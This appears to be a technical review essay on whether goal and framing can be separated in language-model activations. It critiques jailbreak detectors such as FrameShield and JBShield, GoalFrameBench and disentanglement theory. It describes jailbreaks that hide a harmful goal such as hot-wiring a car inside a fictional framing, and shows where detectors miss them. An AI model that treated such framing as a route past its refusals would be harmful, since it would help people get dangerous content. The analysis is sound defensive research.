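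We can work out what happened in these cases. If $e$ is the share of prompts that a detector gets wrong and $t$ is the share that are harmful and caught, then

$$F_1=\frac{2t}{2t+e}$$

so accuracy and F1 together determine $t$. Assume that half of the test prompts were harmful, which is compatible with every cell in the table after allowing for rounding. On Mistral-7B, JBShield then caught about 87% of the harmful prompts and flagged about 45% of the harmless ones. FrameShield-Last caught about 60% and flagged about 2%. Its higher accuracy comes from avoiding false alarms, and its F1 is lower because it misses more harmful prompts. Which is better depends on what each kind of error costs.

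By the same calculation, FrameShield-Last caught 98% of the harmful prompts on Llama2-7B but also flagged about 82% of the harmless ones. On Vicuna-7B and Qwen2-0.5B, it flagged about 65% of the harmless ones. The threshold was supposed to flag only 5% of harmless prompts. Either the harmless framing vectors are far from normally distributed, or the harmless test prompts differ from the reference set.

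JBShield's accuracy on GoalFrameBench was far below the 0.95 average that Zhang and colleagues report on their own data. This may be partly because GoalFrameBench's harmless prompts look more like its harmful ones, which makes source and style less useful for telling them apart. Accuracy also depends on the kind of jailbreak. In the original tests on Mistral-7B, with 30 calibration prompts, it was 0.82 to 0.84 on three kinds, including the kind used as seeds for GoalFrameBench, and at least 0.97 on the other six.

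Farzam and colleagues also compared the detectors on the seed prompts, where FrameShield-Last was usually more accurate than JBShield. For Mistral-7B, FrameShield-Last had an accuracy of 0.92 and an F1 of 0.64, while JBShield had 0.88 for both. Under the standard definition of F1, FrameShield-Last's figures are possible only if at most 16% of the test prompts were harmful, whereas JBShield's require at least 40%, so the two don't seem to have been tested on the same mix of prompts. If 16% of the prompts were harmful, a detector that labelled every prompt harmless would have an accuracy of 0.84, so this comparison is weak evidence that FrameShield is better.

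### Is the detector responding to framing?

FrameShield relies on harmless prompts being framed differently from jailbreaks. But according to an appendix, Farzam and colleagues made harmless prompts by putting harmless goals into the framings of harmful ones. If the framing stayed the same, a framing vector without any information about goals would be identical for a harmful prompt and its harmless counterpart, so no detector could use that vector to tell them apart.

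Suppose the reference set contains one of the four prompts, the question about tyres framed as a scene in a novel. A detector that used only framing would then let the request to hot-wire a car pass, because it is framed the same way. To flag that request, the detector would need some information about the goal.

FrameShield's success on GoalFrameBench may therefore depend on leakage that a cleaner separation would remove. Alternatively, GPT-4.1 may have changed the framing slightly when it rewrote the goal. Either could produce high accuracy, so high accuracy is poor evidence that ReDAct has isolated framing. Training a classifier to recognise harmful goals from the framing vectors, using only prompts with matched framings, would show how much information about harm those vectors contain.

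For some models, a test on unfamiliar kinds of goal also suggests that FrameShield uses more than framing. Farzam and colleagues divided the prompts into categories such as fraud and misinformation, built the reference set from some categories and tested FrameShield on the others. If the detector used only framing, a change of goal category shouldn't affect its accuracy much. FrameShield-Crit's accuracy fell from 0.94 to 0.65 on Qwen2.5-7B, from 0.81 to 0.59 on Vicuna-13B and from 0.89 to 0.75 on Qwen3-4B. It rose on three other models, for example from 0.76 to 0.83 on Llama-3-8B.

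Farzam and colleagues interpret the results as strong generalisation because most gaps are relatively small. The largest drops suggest that the goal affects the scores in some models, although framings may also differ between categories. The researchers held categories out of the reference set, which is an easier test of generalisation than training ReDAct itself without them.

### GPT-4.1's style

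One model wrote nearly all the variations, and language models have recognisable styles. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) describes classifiers that identified which model had written a text and lost little accuracy when the words were shuffled. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, could detect differences even between adapted versions of the same base model.

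A style shared by every prompt wouldn't distort distances within GoalFrameBench, but ReDAct would never have learned to ignore other styles. FrameShield's reference set has the same limitation. A harmless request typed by a person, with spelling mistakes and no scenario, could look unusual just because GPT-4.1 didn't write it. The monitor that flagged nearly every harmless Swahili conversation made this kind of error.

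Writing style can also be a confounder. The harmful seed prompts came from an earlier collection, so a detector that compares them with harmless prompts written by GPT-4.1 could partly be detecting the author. Having several models and people write both kinds of prompt would break the link between author and harmfulness.

The instructions to GPT-4.1 may also have made framing pairs too easy to match. When changing a goal, it had to keep the scenario's style, tone, length and structure, so two prompts in a framing pair can share whole phrases, and the framing head could match them by wording. Paraphrasing one prompt in each pair would test whether the head still detects the framing.

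Farzam and colleagues published their instructions and some examples but not the full corpus. Other researchers can generate similar data, but they can't check whether the original pairs share a goal or a framing, count the groups used to calculate the η² values, or repeat the comparison on the same prompts.

### Grouping requests by goal

GoalFrameBench would suit a test of clustering by goal, since it is known which of its prompts share a goal. The test would need goals and framings that ReDAct hadn't seen in training. Researchers could run k-means on the goal vectors and on the original activations, then count how often prompts with the same goal end up in the same cluster. They should also try a simpler method, such as erasing framing with LEACE, fitted only to harmless prompts. If that worked equally well, there would be little reason to train a two-headed network for this purpose.

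The η² values leave the result of such a test uncertain. Goal is the largest identified influence on the goal vectors in most of the models, which is encouraging. But differences between goals account for less than half the variance in those vectors, and k-means could cluster by some other prominent feature, as it did with the random words added to film reviews.

A network built for clustering also need not preserve everything in the activation. *From Shallow to Deep* (2026) is closer to this, although its purpose is to keep a model aware of a harmful request while it writes its answer. It treats style as a nuisance and trains on pairs with the same intent but different styles so that their representations match, with another loss term to keep representations spread out. The method has no separate vector for framing, so it would suit an analyst who wants to group requests by goal, but not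 one who wants to find disguised requests by their framing.

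## Can the separation ever be complete?

ReDAct's goal and framing vectors each contain information about the other factor, some of it deliberately kept, and LEACE leaves nuisance information that a nonlinear classifier can recover. Better methods might leave less, but a method can find the separate factors only if something in the data determines what they are, and unlabelled data don't determine them. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved this for disentangled representations, in which each factor of the input has its own coordinate or group of coordinates.

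### Two factors and a rotation

Suppose that prompts vary by degrees in goal, $z_1$, and in framing, $z_2$, and that the two are independent standard Gaussian variables. Their joint density is

$$p(z_1,z_2)=\frac{1}{2\pi}\,e^{-(z_1^2+z_2^2)/2}$$

This depends only on the distance from the origin, so a rotation doesn't change it. Rotating by 45 degrees gives

$$u_1=\frac{z_1-z_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad u_2=\frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt2}$$

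The new coordinates are also independent standard Gaussians, but each gets half its variance from goal and half from framing. Any process that turns $z_1$ and $z_2$ into activations can be rewritten as one that starts from $u_1$ and $u_2$, rotates them back, and produces the same activations. An analyst who has only the activations therefore can't tell which pair produced them. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that this holds even with infinitely many examples.

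The theorem covers any independent factors that have a probability density. If the factors are uniform, for example, we can convert each to a Gaussian by matching percentiles, rotate, and convert back. This gives two new independent uniform factors, each a mix of the original two. Yes-or-no factors fall outside the theorem but have a similar problem. In the four-prompt example, we can define "match" as +1 if goal and framing have the same sign and −1 otherwise. Match is independent of goal, so goal and match describe the four equally common prompts as well as goal and framing do.

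Locatello and colleagues leave open the possibility of separation on real data, which may have structure that a method can exploit if its built-in assumptions suit that structure. A sparse autoencoder, for instance, is built on the assumption that few features are active at once. The theorem shows that some such assumption is necessary, but nothing guarantees that the one chosen is right. In their experiments on more than 12,000 models trained on images, the random seed and the settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and they found no reliable way to identify the well-separated models without labels.

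### What pairs add

Pairs of inputs that share a factor can rule out the rotation. If two prompts have the same goal but their framing differs by $\delta$, only $z_2$ changes in the original coordinates, whereas both rotated coordinates change, $u_1$ by $-\delta/\sqrt2$ and $u_2$ by $\delta/\sqrt2$. An analyst who knows that each pair shares exactly one factor can therefore reject the rotated coordinates, even without knowing which factor is shared.

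Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020) proved a general version in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*. Given unlimited pairs of inputs and the number of factors that change in each pair, any model of the assumed form that fits the data must give every factor its own coordinate, though it may reorder or stretch the coordinates. The proof assumes that the factors are continuous and independent, that a smooth, invertible function turns them into inputs, and that the set of shared factors varies enough between pairs to isolate each factor. Locatello and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions may not hold in practice.

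Independence is an obvious problem for safety data, since people probably disguise harmful requests more often than harmless ones. Von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, drop this condition and aim for less. They separate only two blocks: content, which stays the same within every pair, and style, which may change. One of their theorems concerns an encoder $g$ that minimises

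$$L(g)=\mathbb{E}\,\|g(x)-g(\tilde x)\|^2-H(g(x))$$

where $x$ and $\tilde x$ are the two inputs in a pair. The first term makes the encoder ignore whatever changes within pairs. The second rewards high entropy $H$, meaning outputs that are well spread out, so that the encoder doesn't map everything to the same point. Under their conditions, the result contains all the information about content and depends on nothing else. Contrastive training, which ReDAct also uses, works in roughly this way.

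The theorem also requires the encoder's output to have exactly as many coordinates as the content. If it has more, the entropy term rewards the encoder for filling the spare ones with style. Nobody knows how many coordinates a request's goal needs, so spare coordinates may be another source of leakage in ReDAct.

In simulations with five content and five style variables, von Kügelgen and colleagues measured how much of the variance in each group a nonlinear regression could predict from the learned content representation.

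| Simulated data | Content predicted | Style predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Every style variable changes in every pair | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| Each changes with probability 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| As above, with correlations within each block | 0.98 | 0.37 |
| As above, and style depends on content | 0.99 | 0.80 |

Some of the 0.80 is to be expected, because even a perfect content representation would partly predict style if style depends on content. The 0.37 is clearer evidence of incomplete separation, because content and style are independent in that row and a perfect representation would score zero. The theorem assumes unlimited data and perfect training, which the simulation did not have.

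### Where language breaks the conditions

Content has to be identical within each pair, and a paraphrase rarely achieves that. In *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments*, Wibisono and Wang (2026) needed to separate style from content to find out which features of a text influence its readers, for example which style of course description attracts students. They told Llama 3.1 8B to paraphrase news headlines while strictly preserving the content. In one headline, Whoopi Goldberg tells "racist fantasy fans" to get a job. In the paraphrase, she addresses fans of racist fantasy. An encoder trained on this pair would learn to ignore whether the fans or the fantasy is racist.

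Style has to be able to change in every respect, because anything that stays constant within pairs counts as content. The framing pairs in GoalFrameBench also share their tone, length and structure, so the framing vector can encode these too, whether or not an analyst would call them framing. Von Kügelgen and colleagues stress that the choice of edits defines what content is, and their tests on images show that the effect of this choice can be hard to predict. Neither cropping a picture nor distorting its colours should change what kind of object it shows, but a classifier could identify the object from the learned content only 28% of the time when the pairs differed by large crops and 42% when they differed in colour, compared with 97% when they differed in both.

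The theorem also requires every combination of content and style to be possible. In Wibisono and Wang's example, all the positive reviews in a dataset are about food and all the negative ones are about drinks, which would make it difficult or impossible to separate sentiment from subject. Similarly, many goals and framings can't be combined into a coherent prompt.

Finally, the factors have to be continuous, and the input has to determine them. Words are discrete, although von Kügelgen and colleagues expect their results to hold more broadly. The second requirement may matter more for safety. Either a thief or an owner who has lost the keys could ask how to hot-wire a car. If the property of interest is the user's intention and not just the request, the text doesn't determine it, so no representation of the text can recover it.

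### Splitting activations with edited prompts

In *Invariant Features in Language Models*, Dasgupta, Tanvir and Zhong (2026) used edited prompts to split the activations of nine language models into an invariant part, intended to capture meaning, and a nuisance part, intended to capture wording. Their 57,400 prompts form 1,400 groups, each with one original, 20 paraphrases and 20 prompts with a different meaning. Half of the prompts with a different meaning stay on the original's topic, and half change it. For an original about the official language of France, the first kind includes a question about France's currency, and the second includes a question about rivers in South America.

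Dasgupta and colleagues compute a separate split for each group and layer, using half of the edits and keeping the rest for testing:

1. Subtract the original's last-token activation from that of each edited prompt.
2. Summarise how far the paraphrases move the activation in each direction in a matrix $S_{\text{same}}$, the average of $\Delta\Delta^\top$ over the differences $\Delta$. Do the same for the prompts with a different meaning to get $S_{\text{diff}}$.
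3. Find the directions $v$ with the highest ratio

$$\lambda(v)=\frac{v^\top S_{\text{diff}}\,v}{v^\top (S_{\text{same}}+\epsilon I)\,v}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

4. Project the activation onto the top directions to get the invariant part. The nuisance part is everything else.

The original prompt is the plain question about tyres. Setting it in a novel moves the activation by (0, 6), and asking about hot-wiring instead of tyres moves it by (2, 0). The ratio is 4/ε along the goal axis and 0 along the framing axis, so the method selects the goal axis even though framing moves the activation three times as far.

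With real activations, the split depends heavily on the edits. Ten prompts with a different meaning can produce at most ten directions with a ratio above zero. Any aspect of meaning that those ten prompts didn't change may fall into the nuisance part, because the nuisance part is whatever is left over.

To test the split, Dasgupta and colleagues replaced one part of an activation with the same part from another prompt in the group, then let the model continue. They measured the change in the model's next-token probabilities using KL divergence, which is zero if nothing changes. The table gives the range over the nine models.

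| Part replaced | Taken from a paraphrase | Taken from a prompt with a different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant | 0.034–0.052 | 0.337–0.427 |
| Nuisance | 0.118–0.149 | 0.109–0.138 |

As intended, replacing the invariant part had a large effect only when the meaning changed. But with paraphrases, replacing the nuisance part changed the output about three times as much as replacing the invariant part did. The effect should have been small if the nuisance part held only irrelevant wording, so Dasgupta and colleagues conclude that it may still contain some meaning.

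It may, but the bottom row suggests that meaning isn't the main reason for the change. If it were, prompts with a different meaning should have had a larger effect than paraphrases, but their effect was slightly smaller in all nine models. For three groups, the paper also reports replacements from unrelated groups, which changed the output even less (0.01 to 0.11).

Wording is a more likely explanation, because the next word does depend on it. For example, some of the paraphrases turn a question into a statement, which changes what should come next. The invariant part is designed to differ very little between paraphrases, so replacing it was bound to have a small effect. Combining parts of two prompts can also produce an activation that the model would never compute itself, which could disturb the output whatever the parts contain. A more direct test would be to train a classifier on only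 the nuisance part to distinguish paraphrases from prompts with a different meaning.

### Finding concepts that change behaviour

Another approach is to let the model's behaviour define the factors. *Causal Differentiating Concepts* (Goyal, Daumé and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a model that reads a short biography and judges whether the person earns a six-figure salary. It usually answers yes for lawyers and no for painters, but for accountants the answer depends on gender. The probability of a yes therefore falls into four classes, and two concepts, occupation and gender, explain them.

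A concept differentiates two classes if changing it alone can move some input from one class to the other, and changing any other single concept cannot. The method assumes that every concept differentiates at least one pair of classes, and that the log-odds between classes are linear in the concepts. It trains a small layer on top of the language model so that the layer's output predicts the class and, for each pair of classes, some pair of examples differs in only one coordinate of that output.

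Prediction alone recovers the concepts only up to an affine transformation, which allows rotations such as the 45-degree one. Single-coordinate differences rule out these rotations, much as pairs with a shared factor do. Goyal and colleagues proved that prediction and single-coordinate differences together recover the concepts up to their order and scale. The method needs the classes of behaviour but no labels for the concepts.

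Other guarantees also depend on extra assumptions. *Beyond the Black Box* (2025) cites results that rely on additional labels, linear representations or sparsity. *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation* (2025) assumes that the concepts in a language model influence one another sparsely.

Goyal and colleagues tested their method on real biographies with simulated behaviour, which they designed to fit the sparsity assumption. They scored disentanglement from 0 to 1, where 1 means that each coordinate captures at most one concept. On Llama 3.1 8B, the method scored 0.86. A baseline that learned to predict the class and reconstruct its input, but without the requirement of single-coordinate differences, scored 0.05. Sparse autoencoders reached at most 0.76, even when the researchers used the true labels to choose the best feature for each concept. The method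 therefore separated concepts much better than the baseline, but the separation was still incomplete even on data designed to suit the method.

They also applied it to refusals by Llama 3.1 8B, with three classes for high, medium and low probability of refusing. Harmful, harmless and merely alarming prompts formed groups that differed along one coordinate at a time, and the researchers interpret the two coordinates as harmfulness and topic. They admit that sparsity is hard to verify, but take this result as a sign that the assumption suits real data. This is weak evidence, because the training rewards single-coordinate differences whether or not the assumption is true. The three kinds of prompt also came from different datasets, so the harmfulness coordinate may partly reflect which dataset a prompt came from.

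Jailbreaks can violate the sparsity assumption. Suppose a chatbot refuses the plain request to hot-wire a car and answers the other three prompts. Changing either the goal or the framing turns the refusal into an answer, so neither concept differentiates refusals from answers. Dividing the answers by subject would solve the problem, since only a change of framing leads from the refusal to an explanation of hot-wiring, and only a change of goal leads to advice about tyres. But the analyst would then have built the goal into the classes, and the method is meant to discover it.

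### Faulty methods or dependent factors?

Some leakage clearly comes from the method. Wibisono and Wang wrote simple sentences that praised or criticised a food or a drink, with subject and sentiment independent. A classifier using either of two existing style embeddings, whose developers count sentiment as style, could still tell food from drink, with 96% and 97% accuracy. Wibisono and Wang then trained their own encoders on pairs of sentences that shared content or style. With their style embedding, accuracy for food and drink fell to 52%, about as good as guessing, while sentiment could still be identified every time. The comparison is uneven because the existing embeddings were built for general use and the new one for these sentences, but it shows that nearly complete separation was possible.

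The same approach failed on 20,000 real headlines. To make pairs with the same style, Llama kept each headline's grammatical skeleton and changed the subject to university life, so the encoder learned a "style" that was mostly grammar. When Wibisono and Wang gave headlines the style of other headlines, much of the content disappeared. For example, "West Australians boast about their abundance of lettuce" became "Australia unleashes savagery on outdoor vegetarians". They blame the narrow definition of style, which better pairs might fix. Results for restaurant reviews written by Llama fell in between. Most reviews kept their original positive or negative sentiment when given the style of 100 others, but one complaint about an extremely salty dish came out positive on average.

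Better pairs won't help separate factors that depend on each other. When goal and framing are correlated, even a perfect goal vector can predict framing. Correlation is the mildest case, because a balanced test set removes its effect.

The separation is harder when changing the framing also changes the goal. If a user asks for a letter that will intimidate a neighbour, rewriting the request to ask for a friendly letter changes the goal as well as the tone, because the user wanted to threaten the neighbour. The four prompts about cars may have the same problem. A scene in which a mechanic explains hot-wiring can be convincing with much less detail than real instructions need, so the novel prompt and the plain question may not have quite the same goal.

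Sentiment in reviews raises a similar difficulty. Other researchers usually treat it as style, but reversing it changes what the review says. Wibisono and Wang let the user decide what has to stay fixed in each application. *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models* (2026) takes a similar view of the hidden strategies behind a model's text. Many ways of dividing them up fit a powerful pretrained model equally well, so the researcher has to choose a useful one.

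An experiment could help distinguish the two explanations in the case of goal and framing. Researchers would write every goal in every framing and ask people whether each version still requests the same thing. If a classifier could predict the framing from the goal vectors of new prompts on which people agreed, the method would be at fault. If people often disagreed, no method could cleanly separate goal from framing in those requests.
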